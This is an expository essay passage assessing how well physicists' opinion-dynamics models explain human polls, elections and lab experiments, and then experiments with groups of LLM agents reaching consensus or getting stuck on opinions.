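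Demirer and colleagues have some evidence that firms use AI in chains. Steps done by AI occur next to one another in a workflow far more often than they would by chance. This supports their account of how firms choose, but it doesn't show that firms switch suddenly as models improve.

Firms also have different thresholds. If checking takes 5 minutes at one firm and 30 at another, with the other figures at their original values, their thresholds are about 88% and 97%. Thousands of firms spread across that range would switch one after another as accuracy rose, so the economy would change gradually even though each firm changed abruptly. For all of them to switch together, they would need to have similar costs or influence one another, for example if each firm that adopts AI makes adoption cheaper or safer for the next. Measuring that influence requires data on firms, which experiments on networks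 cannot provide.

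## Whether human opinion follows the physicists' models

Physicists have studied influence among voters for much longer than influence among firms. Starnini and colleagues review many opinion models, and three of the best known are simple enough to run by hand.

### Three rules for changing an opinion

In the voter model, a random member of a group copies the opinion of another random member or a random neighbour, and the step repeats. Suppose three people in a group of ten hold opinion A and the rest hold B. At each step, a switch from A to B is as likely as a switch from B to A, so support for A changes by chance, with no tendency to rise or fall, until everyone agrees. The probability that they agree on A is 30%, A's share at the start.

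This rule has no adjustable majority force. A transition appears only if people sometimes ignore the others and choose at random. In a group of N people, if the probability of doing so is below about 2/N, the group spends most of its time near unanimity. Above that value, it tends to stay near an even split. The threshold is 2% in a group of 100 and 0.02% in a group of 10,000. Because the threshold approaches zero as the group grows, the transition is a finite-size effect and not a phase transition in the strict sense.

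Serge Galam's majority rule makes people follow small groups instead of individuals. As Galam (2016) explains in *The Trump phenomenon, an explanation from sociophysics*, people meet in random groups of up to five or six, everyone in a group adopts the opinion of its majority, and then they all mix again. If every group has three members and a share p of the population supports A, the share after one round is the probability that at least two members of a group support A:

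p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Support for opinion A falls from 40% to 35%, then to 28%, 20% and 10%. The tipping point is 50%, so whichever opinion starts ahead wins.

Groups of four can tie, and Galam assumes that a tied group falls back on a shared prejudice, such as a preference for the status quo when the question is a reform. If ties always go to A, the tipping point drops to 23%. Support for A that starts at 25% then rises to 26%, 28%, 32%, 38%, 48% and 66%, so a minority becomes a majority in six rounds. If ties always go to B, A needs more than 77% to survive.

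Some people never change their minds, and Galam calls them inflexibles. Suppose a share a of the population always supports A, nobody is equally stubborn about B, and all groups have three members. The share after each round is then

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + a(1 − p)².

The extra term comes from groups in which a lone A supporter refuses to join the two B supporters. Support for A can settle only at 100% or where 2p² − (1 + a)p + a = 0. That equation has no real solution if a is between 3 − 2√2, or about 17%, and 100%. With 16% inflexibles and no other supporters at first, support for A stops growing at 23%. With 18%, A eventually wins over everyone. The transition is abrupt, and the critical mass, the smallest share of inflexibles that can overturn a settled majority, is about 17%.

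The third rule, bounded confidence, treats an opinion as a position on a scale, and people move closer only to those who already hold similar views. In the Deffuant model, two people chosen at random compare opinions and, if the gap is small enough, each moves part of the way towards the other. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, everyone moves at once to the average of all opinions within a certain distance of their own.

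Five people who follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule start with opinions at 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they listen to anyone within 2 points, the first two meet at 1.5, the last two meet at 8.5, the person at 5 stays alone, and no one moves again. If they listen to anyone within 3 points, the person at 5 links the two sides, and after five rounds everyone is at 5. The control parameter is tolerance, the largest gap across which people still listen. In large groups whose opinions start evenly spread, the rule leads to consensus once tolerance exceeds roughly a fifth of the scale. Below that, the group splits into two or more camps that no longer influence one another.

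### A test on the European Social Survey

In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) ran the most demanding test of such models so far. They fitted four models to the early rounds of a survey and used them to predict the later rounds, one at a time. Two were the Deffuant and Hegselmann–Krause models. The third used a rule derived from earlier experiments on how people change their opinions, and the fourth, by Duggins, added psychological traits such as intolerance and conformity.

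They measured a model's error by how far people would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the predicted spread of opinions into the actual one. On a scale from 0 to 1, if a tenth of people would have to move by 0.3, the error is 0.03. They added up the errors over all rounds and compared the total with that of the "no change" null model:

V = 1 − (model's error)/(error of "no change").

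A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does only as well as the null model, which predicts no change, scores 0. If the null model's total error is 0.40, a model with an error of 0.10 scores 0.75 and one with an error of 0.50 scores −0.25.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras first checked that their method could work. They used each model to generate 100 artificial histories of 1,000 people over ten rounds, then fitted the same model to the first five rounds without using the original settings. The fitted models predicted about as well as the originals, and three of the four still did when the researchers added a little noise. The exception was the Duggins model, which depends so much on chance that 72% of its reruns did worse than "no change" even with the correct settings.

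The real data came from the European Social Survey, which has asked people in more than 30 countries about their views every two years or so since 2002. Moor-Smith and Carpentras used the 11 countries that had followed the standard procedure in all 11 rounds. Answers to many questions had barely changed, so they kept only series whose round-to-round changes added up to at least 0.3. The six they chose from these covered trust in other people in Hungary, happiness and religious belief in Portugal, attitudes to immigration in Britain, trust in the United Nations in Slovenia, and satisfaction with democracy in Finland.

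On all six, the scores clustered around zero, and no model consistently beat "no change". This was because the fitting program had usually found the smallest error by "freezing" the model, which means switching off the influence between people that the model was supposed to describe. It did this by cutting the number of conversations to almost none, reducing tolerance to almost zero or shrinking the distance over which people could affect one another.

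An important limitation of the survey is that it interviews different people in each round. Moor-Smith and Carpentras assume that the samples are large enough to represent the population. With 1,500 respondents per round, two samples from a population whose opinions had not changed would typically differ by about 0.01. The selected series changed by an average of at least 0.03 per round, so sampling error could hide part of a real pattern but probably not all of it. A bigger problem is that researchers cannot tell from such data who changed. If a thousand people become more trusting and a thousand others become less so, the overall spread may stay the same, even if conversations caused every change.

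Moor-Smith and Carpentras acknowledge that the score also favours models that give nearly the same result every time, and they warn against extending their findings to all opinion models. Still, one of the four models used a rule for individual behaviour based on experiments, and it failed too. A rule that describes how people respond in a laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to how a country's opinions change over two years.

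At least one of the failures follows from the mathematics. In the Deffuant model, two people who influence each other move equal distances toward each other, so the average opinion never changes. No setting of the model can reproduce a fall in trust in the United Nations across Slovenia. A war, a scandal or a new government can easily change the average, but the model includes no such events.

### Voting patterns across US counties

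The voter model has done better with variation around the average. In *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?*, Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues (2013) asked whether copying could explain how votes vary from county to county in US presidential elections. Between 1980 and 2012, the national result swung between the parties, but the spread of county results around the average stayed about the same, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Nearby counties voted alike, and the similarity declined with the logarithm of distance, so each doubling of distance reduced it by about the same amount.

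In Fernández-Gracia and colleagues' version of the model, people copy others in their home county half of the time and in the county where they work the other half. Census data on commuting determine who can meet whom. People also copy imperfectly, and this noise represents every influence other than contact with others. The researchers adjusted the amount of noise until the spread of county results matched the real one. The model also reproduced how the similarity between county results declines with distance, which they had not used in the fit. Removing long-distance commutes worsened the match.

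This is real evidence, because the model used measured contacts and reproduced a pattern it had not been fitted to. But the same decline with distance appears in many noisy processes that spread gradually across a surface, so it does not distinguish copying from other explanations. Neighbouring counties also share industries, churches and television stations, which could make them vote alike even if nobody copied anyone.

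Fernández-Gracia and colleagues also started the model from the 2000 results and compared its output with the 2004 results. For 80% of counties, the predicted difference from the national average was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the actual one. For congressional districts, the range was 0.9 to 1.1. Most counties lean the same way from one election to the next, so to judge these figures we would need to know how accurate it would have been to predict that every county would differ from the average as it did in 2000.

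The researchers say their model is not meant to predict which party wins. Apart from the noise, copying leaves the total number of supporters unchanged, much as the Deffuant model leaves the average unchanged. The researchers suggest that a model of the national result would need other elements, such as the mass media.

*Voting Contagion* (2016) covers a longer period, from 1920 to 2012, and attributes much of the variation between counties to changes in the strength of peer influence. It reports that one model fits the distributions of county results in all states and elections, and uses the model to build an index of social influence. The index has the same weakness as working out β from a group's lead. Unless someone measures influence separately, the index may just be another description of the spread of the votes.

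### A committed minority in the laboratory

Damon Centola and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by controlling the influence themselves. They put people into online groups of 20 to 30, where members met in random pairs and named a face in a photograph. Each pair earned money if both members gave the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. Minorities of less than about 25% of the group failed to overturn the convention, while those at or above that level succeeded.

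This fits the idea of a critical mass well. The researchers set the control parameter, the share of committed members, and those members stayed committed because they were confederates following instructions. But the researchers could not locate the threshold exactly with groups this small, since one extra confederate in a group of 24 raises the share by about four percentage points.

The 25% figure is also not universal. In the voter model, a single person who never changes her mind will eventually convert everyone else, as long as nobody is equally stubborn on the other side. Galam's rule in groups of three gives a threshold of 17%. In the two-opinion group with no bias, the critical mass is 9% if β is 1.5 and 24% if β is 3. The experiment therefore does not identify one correct model, and the threshold should differ in groups where people care more or less about agreeing.

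A name for a stranger's face is also an unusual kind of opinion. Participants had no reason to prefer one name except that others used it, and they were paid to agree. The organizers of a campaign that has persuaded 25% of a country to oppose immigration can't expect the rest to follow for the same reasons, because most people already have some view of immigration and nobody pays them to match a stranger's.

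### Did polarization jump when friendships multiplied?

Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025) apply the idea of a phase transition to whole countries. In *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, they argue that polarization must rise explosively once people have more than a critical number of close contacts.

Petrova (2026) explains how the model works in *A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division*. Each simulated person takes one of two sides on each of several issues. Two contacts are friends if they agree on most issues and enemies if they do not. At each step, a random person switches sides on one issue. The person keeps the change if it means agreeing more with friends and less with enemies, and otherwise usually reverses it. When people have few contacts, they form many small clusters with different mixtures of views. Above the threshold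 number of contacts, the clusters merge into two large camps that disagree about everything.

The model's order parameter, polarization, is clearly defined as the variance in agreement across pairs of people (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026, *Structural balance in complex networks*). If agreement runs from −1 (opposite views on every issue) to 1 (identical views), most pairs in a mixed society are near 0, so the variance is low. In a society of two opposed camps, every pair is at −1 or 1, so the variance is close to 1.

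The model also has hysteresis. According to Petrova, once the two camps have formed, they dissolve only if the number of contacts falls far below the original threshold.

The evidence from surveys is less clear. Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025), the press release from the institute where the three work, says that the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024, based on 30 surveys with more than 57,000 respondents in Europe and the United States. The polarization data, from the Pew Research Center, cover only the United States. There, the share of people with consistently liberal views rose from 14% in 1999 to 31% in 2017, and the share with consistently conservative views rose from 6% to 16%. This is a large change, but 53% of respondents still belonged to neither group in 2017, which does not look like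 two camps that disagree about everything.

The position of the threshold is also uncertain. The press release puts it between three and four close friends, while Petrova reports about five. If it is five, the average of 4.1 friends is still below it. Both accounts place the sharp rise in friendships and polarization around 2008 to 2010, when smartphones and social media were spreading. These technologies may have caused both increases, and they could have raised polarization in ways unrelated to the number of friends.

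One result counts against reading the rise as an abrupt transition. Thurner and colleagues find that when a few coordinated influencers hold fixed, extreme views, the transition becomes continuous and starts at a lower number of contacts. Petrova reports that 2% of the population is enough. Real countries have many influencers, so the version of the model that includes them is more realistic, and it predicts a gradual change.

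Other researchers doubt that close friendships multiplied. Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst (2026) wrote in the subtitle of their response letter, *More social interactions, more polarization?*, that the evidence "is not there". Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026) agree in *More connections, higher polarization* that the increase is not well established, and note that many writers have instead described a "friendship recession". They think that people have gained acquaintances. In data from Spanish schools, networks with a larger share of weak ties had more of the patterns that status hierarchies produce, and were also more polarized. However, this correlation between schools is little evidence of what happened to whole countries after 2008.

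Modellers also disagree about whether more connection increases or reduces polarization. Pham, Redner and colleagues (2025) note in *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* that polarization in the usual models comes from too little interaction, whereas in their model, as in Thurner's, it increases as people become more connected. Pérez-Martínez, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2025) find in *Social polarization promoted by sparse higher-order interactions* that meeting in groups can greatly increase polarization where people have few contacts, and reduce it where everyone is connected to everyone. Because it is easy to build a model that links connection to polarization, the link needs support from data about real contacts.

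Vaccario and colleagues reach a similar judgment about the wider theory that people befriend their friends' friends and their enemies' enemies. The evidence is strongest for groups of three people and weakest for whole societies, but the claim about polarization requires the theory to hold for whole societies.

### Galam's forecasts of 2016 and 2020

Galam has gone further than most physicists by publishing forecasts before elections. In August 2016, when polls favoured Hillary Clinton, he argued that Donald Trump could still win. He reasoned that Trump's shocking statements cost him supporters at first, but also activated prejudices that many people held without admitting it. When angry voters then argued about Trump in small groups and ended in a tie, those prejudices would lead them to favour him.

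Galam illustrates this with an example in which Trump's support falls from 65% to 40% while ties go against him. A shocking statement then cuts it to 16%, but ties now go in his favour, which lowers the tipping point to 15.3%. His support rises slowly and passes 50% after 18 more rounds. In a second example, with a slightly different mix of group sizes, Trump wins if the statement leaves him with 16.4% and loses if it leaves him with 16.2%. No opinion poll is accurate to 0.2 percentage points. Galam himself says the numbers are only illustrations.

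Galam predicted that Trump was "doomed to fail" in the general election if he kept appealing to the same prejudices as in the Republican primaries, because many Democrats did not share them. To win, Trump would need to find prejudices common to both parties, but Galam did not say which these were. Trump won the presidency with 46% of the national vote to Clinton's 48%, whereas the model defines winning as having more than half of the support.

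Galam (2020) describes the earlier forecast differently in *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?*. He writes that he had successfully predicted Trump's victory or, more precisely, had shown why infuriating millions of Americans was a winning strategy. He also recalls that the model at first led him to expect Trump to lose the primaries. He changed his mind while visiting the United States in March 2016, when he decided that Trump could reverse the way ties were broken. The same equation thus produced both forecasts, depending on how Galam read the campaign.

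For 2020 Galam forecast another Trump victory, but Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232. This time Galam thought that both candidates had prejudices and inflexible supporters on their side, so small differences would decide the result. In one example, 30% of voters are committed to each candidate, ties go very slightly in A's favour, and A gets 51%. If B gains one percentage point of committed voters, A gets 49%. Galam estimated which candidate had the advantage from his own impressions of the campaign. A referee called this "a very weak point of the paper", and Galam replied that the necessary data did not exist.

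To his credit, he published the failed forecast with an analysis of what had gone wrong. He concluded that the model was sound and that he had overestimated Trump's share of inflexible supporters. He also argued that his forecast was close, because the Electoral College would have tied if about 21,500 voters in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin had switched sides. But any forecast that names the wrong winner of a close election is close in this sense.

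One hit and one miss is the most likely result of tossing a coin twice. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time would need about 37 elections to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual standard of significance, that they are better than a coin. With one US presidential election every four years, that would take almost 150 years.

*Sociophysics* and the 2016 paper list Galam's other successes, but how well his model has done depends on which forecasts are counted. In 2004 he wrote that, in most of the countries concerned, public debate would turn even a huge majority in favour of the European Union into a majority against it. France rejected the European constitution the following year, and Galam also links this passage to the Brexit vote of 2016. But Spain and Luxembourg approved the constitution in referendums in 2005. A fair test would include every country that held a vote, and compare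 the model with a simple rule such as "the side that leads in the polls will win".

He also wrote before the 2016 election that a Trump defeat would not discredit his approach and that a victory would not prove the model right. That is reasonable for a single vote. But if bad estimates of prejudice and stubbornness can always explain a wrong forecast, even many elections cannot test the equation until someone measures both in advance.

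### When the models work

The results improve with better information about influence. Centola and colleagues controlled the share of committed members and found a clear threshold. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues took commuting data from the census and had partial success. Thurner and colleagues relied on survey estimates of friendship that other researchers dispute, and Galam relied on his impressions. Moor-Smith and Carpentras had no measurements of influence in the five countries and had to infer its strength from the opinions it was supposed to explain.

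A model's success also depends on whether anything besides conversation can change people's minds. In the naming game, no name was better than another, so the bias h in the two-opinion equation stayed close to zero. In the European series, h could change with every recession or election, and none of the models included h. Such events can affect millions of people at once, even if those people never discuss them. A model that contains only conversation may therefore describe how opinions vary around the national average, as the voter model does for US counties, but it will usually miss movements of the average itself, which elections and referendums depend on.

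Researchers could test social influence more fairly by interviewing the same people in every round, asking whom they talk to about the subject, and recording the main events between rounds. They could then check whether people move towards the views of those they talk to, after allowing for changes that affect everyone. If the model still fit the data best with the effect of conversations set to zero, this would be much stronger evidence that conversations matter little over two years.

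## Whether groups of AI agents follow the physicists' models

Groups of AI agents are much easier to study than groups of voters. An LLM agent is a large language model that acts, answers or communicates as one member of a group. Researchers can control everything an agent reads, ask it the same question hundreds of times, and measure how it responds to a majority before letting a group interact. They can also restart the group from the same point with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a country. Experiments on AI agents are currently the best case for using physicists' models on a group whose members communicate in words.

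### Nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine language models, including versions of Google's Gemma and Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political, though one was "cats" against "dogs". In each run, each of 50 copies of one model started with one opinion from a pair. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous answers.

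The researchers first measured how often an agent chose opinion A as the split of opinions in the list varied. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the answers fitted the two-opinion formula, which gave a majority force β and a bias h. Each pair can therefore be plotted for each model on a phase diagram of β against h, which the spinodal line divides into two regions. In one, a group can stay stuck on the opinion its members are biased against, while in the other it always returns to the opinion they favour. The region where groups can get stuck contained more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

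One of these pairs was "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents started from an even split, they always settled on self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some runs settled on each position, and when 90% did, almost all runs stayed with biological sex classification. Groups of the same model chose renewable energy over fossil fuels from every starting point, as the phase diagram predicts.

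The main test covered 20 random pairs for each model. The researchers started each group with 95% of its agents on the disfavoured side and ran each combination ten times, for 1,800 runs. They report that the spinodal line correctly separated the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered, but they give no count of exceptions.

De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group "collectively misaligned". The term means only that the group holds an opinion it would not have reached from an even split, and that opinion could be as harmless as a preference for dogs. The result still matters for safety because developers mostly test agents one at a time, and every member of a stuck group could pass such a test.

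The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion. They calculated the critical mass of such agents from β and h, and the observed thresholds clustered around the calculated ones. Some groups kept the new opinion after the fixed agents had left, an effect called hysteresis, although no individual agent remembered anything. But in the renewable-energy example, the group returned to its original opinion after the fixed agents left, even though these had greatly outnumbered the ordinary agents.

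The size of the hysteresis is less certain. The researchers changed the share of fixed agents in stages and ran 50 steps at each stage before measuring. If a step means one agent's choice, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent reconsidered about once per stage. Part of the difference between the results when the share was rising and when it was falling may then come from groups that had not yet settled.

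### What the agreement with theory is evidence for

De Marzo and colleagues also rescaled all their measured curves and found that they fell on a single line. This is fairly weak evidence for the magnet equation. Each curve has its own β and h, chosen to make it fit, so almost any collection of S-shaped curves would line up. For example, a cumulative bell curve never differs from the best-matching tanh curve by more than about one percentage point.

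The predicted boundary is stronger evidence, because the researchers fitted β and h without using the groups' outcomes, so the boundary could have been in the wrong place. But it does not prove that the curve is exactly tanh. If agents followed the bell-curve version, the largest bias that a stuck group could withstand at β = 1.5 would be about 0.12 instead of 0.14.

Groups of 50 are too small to show such a difference clearly. In the theory for very large groups, a group can stay stuck on the disfavoured opinion at β = 1.5 and h = 0.10. Chance would free a group of 50 after about 40 rounds on average, while a group of 500 would stay stuck for tens of thousands of rounds. The apparent boundary therefore depends on the group's size and on how long the researchers watch it.

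The experiment also suits a mean-field model by design, because the program shows every agent all the opinions, in random order and under random names. The agents have no memory, so their response curve determines everything that can happen to the group, and the group runs could contradict the theory only if the fitted curves were inaccurate. The theory's success meets one of the six tests, that the individual rule be measured in advance, but it does not show that agents would behave like a magnet if they talked to only a few others.

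Part of the curve's shape may come from how language models work. Fukushima (2026) points out in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* that a model scores each possible answer. When it chooses between two answers, the probability of choosing one is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, and a logistic curve is a rescaled tanh curve. It is more surprising that this difference grows roughly in proportion to the majority's lead.

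This cannot be the whole explanation. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose among possible answers. If that randomness produced the curve, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should make β five times smaller, but De Marzo and colleagues found hardly any change. Most of the randomness probably came from the order of the list and the agents' names, which changed every time. The temperature setting of a language model therefore doesn't correspond well to the temperature of a magnet.

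De Marzo and colleagues also tried five versions of the prompt. The curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough that some pairs of opinions could cross the boundary. Researchers therefore have to measure β for each combination of model and prompt.

### Agents that send each other arguments

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied a more complicated society. They ran about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, on four small language models. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise and exchanged short written arguments with some of the others over eight rounds. The researchers labelled each connection friendly or unfriendly, and agents received messages from friends and opponents in separate inboxes. About two-thirds of the groups discussed maths problems with two possible answers, and the rest discussed political statements.

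In their model, an agent's probability of choosing an answer is a logistic function of the sum of its own leaning and social pressure. The leaning is estimated from the agent's persona and the question. The social pressure is the total of its neighbours' current opinions, adding friends' opinions and subtracting opponents'. As in models of magnets, one number sets the strength of this pressure.

Agents rarely change their minds, so a program that always predicted "no change" would usually be right. To judge the predictions fairly, the researchers gave changes and non-changes equal weight, which lowers that program's score to 50%. The results below are for maths problems that were new to the model.

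| Language model | Average opinion only, next round | One strength, next round | Three strengths, next round | Average opinion only, all rounds | Three strengths, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 70% | 86% | 55% | 68% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 73% | 60% | 81% | 67% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 74% | 51% | 86% | 62% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 51% | 77% | 61% | 63% |

The version closest to a magnet, which uses the same strength for friendly and unfriendly connections, often did little better than chance. On three of the four language models, it did worse than an alternative that ignored the network and used only the group's average opinion. This was because unfriendly connections did not push agents away as strongly as friendly ones attracted them, and in most cases agents moved slightly towards their opponents' answers.

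El and colleagues therefore used three strengths, one for having any connection, one for friendly connections and one for unfriendly ones. With this change, the model predicted the next round well. It also worked on kinds of network it had not been fitted to, where it was the best method in 15 of 16 comparisons for GPT-4o-mini. They repeated the exercise with 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 and half on DeepSeek-V4, and the model scored about 80% when predicting the next round.

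The three-strength model was less impressive at predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions. On random networks like those used for fitting, it beat the best simple rival by as much as 13 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini, but by less than one point in some tests with Gemma and Llama. On other kinds of network, which the researchers tried only with GPT-4o-mini, its lead ranged from about 3 to 26 points. Some prediction error is unavoidable, because the researchers often got different results when they reran groups with the same agents, question and network.

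The fitted strengths also varied a great deal. The total weight of a friendly neighbour ranged from about 1 to 3, depending on the language model and the type of question. This variation is evidence against the idea that the details of individual agents don't matter. The same kind of equation works for all four language models, but researchers have to measure its numbers separately for each one.

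El and colleagues report that their groups are below a "critical temperature", which would explain why agents with weak opinions at first became more certain. They found this temperature by varying how random the choices were in the fitted equation and looking for the setting at which the group's average opinion fluctuated most. They did not vary how random the agents were, so the critical temperature is a property of the equation and an untested prediction about the agents. They also note that, with groups of this size, the peak in fluctuations is only a finite-size counterpart of a phase transition.

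El and colleagues also found that, on maths problems, groups that started with a wrong majority switched to the right answer more often than groups that started with a right majority switched to a wrong one. They attribute this to correct neighbours, who seemed to have more influence than incorrect ones. Fukushima reanalysed their data and found that messages from correct and incorrect neighbours had about the same weight in all four language models. He attributes the difference to the agents' own bias towards the right answer.

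He also warns against looking for a tipping point in these data by comparing how many agents start out correct with how often the group ends up correct. On easier problems, more agents start with the right answer and the group is more likely to finish with it, so the curve can look like a threshold even if the agents don't influence one another.

### Is there a largest group that can agree?

The best-known claim about AI societies is that groups cannot agree once they pass a critical size. It comes from *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), first released in 2024. The researchers used the same kind of list but gave the two opinions meaningless names, such as "k" and "z", and swapped them at random to remove any bias. For most models, β fell as the list grew longer. Llama 3 70B could reach full agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o up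 to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. Models with better scores on general knowledge tests had higher limits. The researchers compared this with primates, where species with a relatively larger neocortex live in larger groups, and with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain around 200 personal relationships.

Their limit concerns unanimity, which is much harder to reach than a lasting majority. When β is large, each agent sides against an overwhelming majority with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and it can easily become unanimous only if this number is below about one. That gives the condition

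β > ½ ln N.

At β = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter, so it will soon become unanimous by chance. A group of 1,000 has about 20 dissenters and will practically never be unanimous, though 98% of its members agree. For any fixed β, unanimity becomes unlikely above some group size, but the threshold for a lasting majority is β = 1 at every size. A group can become too large to hold a lasting majority only if β falls below 1 as the group grows.

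In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) measured β for six models to test whether this happens. It happened for three older models but not for the other three. The figures in this table are not directly comparable, because Itkin looked for the point where β falls to 1, while De Marzo and colleagues looked for the point where it falls to ½ ln N.

| Model | Limit on unanimity (De Marzo and colleagues) | Limit on a lasting majority (Itkin) |
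|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Llama 3.3 in Itkin) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | none |
| GLM-5.2 | not tested | none |

Itkin argues that the limit arises because small majorities in long lists are hard to see without counting, and that it has nothing to do with social life. Agents had trouble only with those cases, and noticed a 75–25 majority in a list of any length. When he added a sentence to GPT-4o's prompt stating how many agents held each opinion, β stopped falling as the group grew, and the limit disappeared. The same sentence made no difference to DeepSeek-chat, which already had no limit.

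De Marzo and colleagues had considered this explanation in their 2025 paper and rejected it. They gave the models sequences of up to 501 letters, with no mention of friends or opinions, and asked which letter was more common. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly followed majorities, was right 80% of the time on the longest and most evenly balanced sequences. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which followed majorities much more strongly, were right about 75% of the time. If poor counting were the only reason models failed to follow majorities, GPT-3.5 Turbo should have followed them at least as well as the other two did.

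One of Itkin's own checks supports them on this point. When he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common in the list, its accuracy did not decline as the list got longer. So GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when asked to, but apparently does not do so reliably when asked to choose an opinion to support. Giving it the tally removes the need to find the majority, but the added sentence may also have drawn more attention to the majority, which Itkin did not test separately.

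Under either explanation, the critical size is a limit of certain models reading a certain kind of list, not a law of AI societies. In their 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues measured β in three newer models with lists of 20 to 500 agents and found that it stayed the same or rose slightly. A website that displays the number of votes for each option would avoid the limit in the same way as Itkin's sentence.

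### Agents that meet in pairs

Larger groups can be more predictable if each agent interacts with only one other at a time. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a memory of its last five games but no information about the rest of the group.

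Running thousands of language models at once would be very expensive, so Flint and colleagues simulated large groups instead. An agent that remembers up to five games, each with four possible outcomes, can have only 1,365 different memories. The team recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, and used these probabilities to simulate the agents' choices. They checked that small groups simulated this way behaved like groups of live models.

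Almost all the groups eventually agreed on a word. In small groups, a few early coincidences often decided which one. As groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" grew, the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

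Above that size, the simulations agreed with a mean-field theory. This is good evidence for the physicists' method, because the effect of group size is one of the six tests and Flint and colleagues checked it over a very wide range. However, their theory is far more detailed than the magnet equation. It tracks the share of agents with each possible memory and uses the measured response to each one, whereas the magnet equation uses only β and h.

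Groups of agents could always settle on the same word even if the agents had no preference before their first game. This can happen if, for example, a failed game makes agents give up one word more readily than the other. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Single agents of all four models had started with nearly the same preferences, so nobody could have predicted the groups' choices from those preferences alone.

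### A prediction that failed

Fukushima wanted to know whether a group of 32 agents could get stuck on a wrong answer if each read messages from only some of the others. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B and judged short claims about climate change, most of them false. He first put 31,824 separate questions to single agents to measure how much each message influenced an agent's judgment. From this he calculated that groups would always reach the right answer if agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the 31 others, and he recorded this prediction before running any groups.

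The prediction was wrong. In 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting split he tried. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started out correct, that side won only 28 to 45% of the time, depending on how many messages the agents read.

Fukushima traced the failure to the bias h. He had measured the influence of messages correctly, but had assumed that agents' biases on his first set of claims would also apply to the four claims the groups discussed. Agents that had read no messages chose the correct side about 72% of the time on a typical claim in the first set, but only 54 to 63% on the other four. With the right bias for each claim, the same equations reproduced what the groups had done.

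The bias came mainly from how the claims were worded. Llama 3.1 8B tended to agree with whatever a claim asserted, so its groups drifted towards accepting false claims. When Fukushima reworded the four claims to state the opposite, making them true, the groups drifted towards accepting them too, and 98 to 100% of the agents ended up correct.

The experiment was also too short to test the original prediction properly. The theory describes where a group ends up after unlimited time, but the runs lasted eight rounds, and groups change slowly near a threshold. Just past the predicted threshold, the theory implies that two-thirds of groups that start with few correct agents would still be wrong after eight rounds.

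The same method worked much better on a second model, Qwen3 8B. For eight new claims, Fukushima used single-agent measurements to calculate what share of agents had to start out correct for the group to settle on the truth. The equations predicted the right type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions. Where there was a tipping point, the calculated share was off by only 0.04 on average. He did these calculations after the group runs but without using their results. No experiment has yet shown the effect he originally predicted, in which a wrong consensus becomes impossible once agents read few enough messages.

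This supports part of the interpretive critics' case. A small change in wording can reverse a group's conclusion, so an equation fitted to one set of statements may fail on another. But AI agents, unlike most voters, will answer the same question thousands of times, so researchers can measure the bias for the exact wording they plan to use.

### Agents outside the laboratory

Companies deploy agents that remember earlier work, use tools and communicate with a changing set of people and programs. Each of these features could change the group's dynamics.

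Whether agents come to agree depends a good deal on who talks to whom. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship stays the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They varied how strongly agents were connected to others who shared their opinion. Agents converged more easily when they had more contacts who disagreed with them, while groups that mostly talked among themselves could keep their own opinions. The two language models behaved differently on similar networks, and telling agents what their neighbours thought also changed the results.

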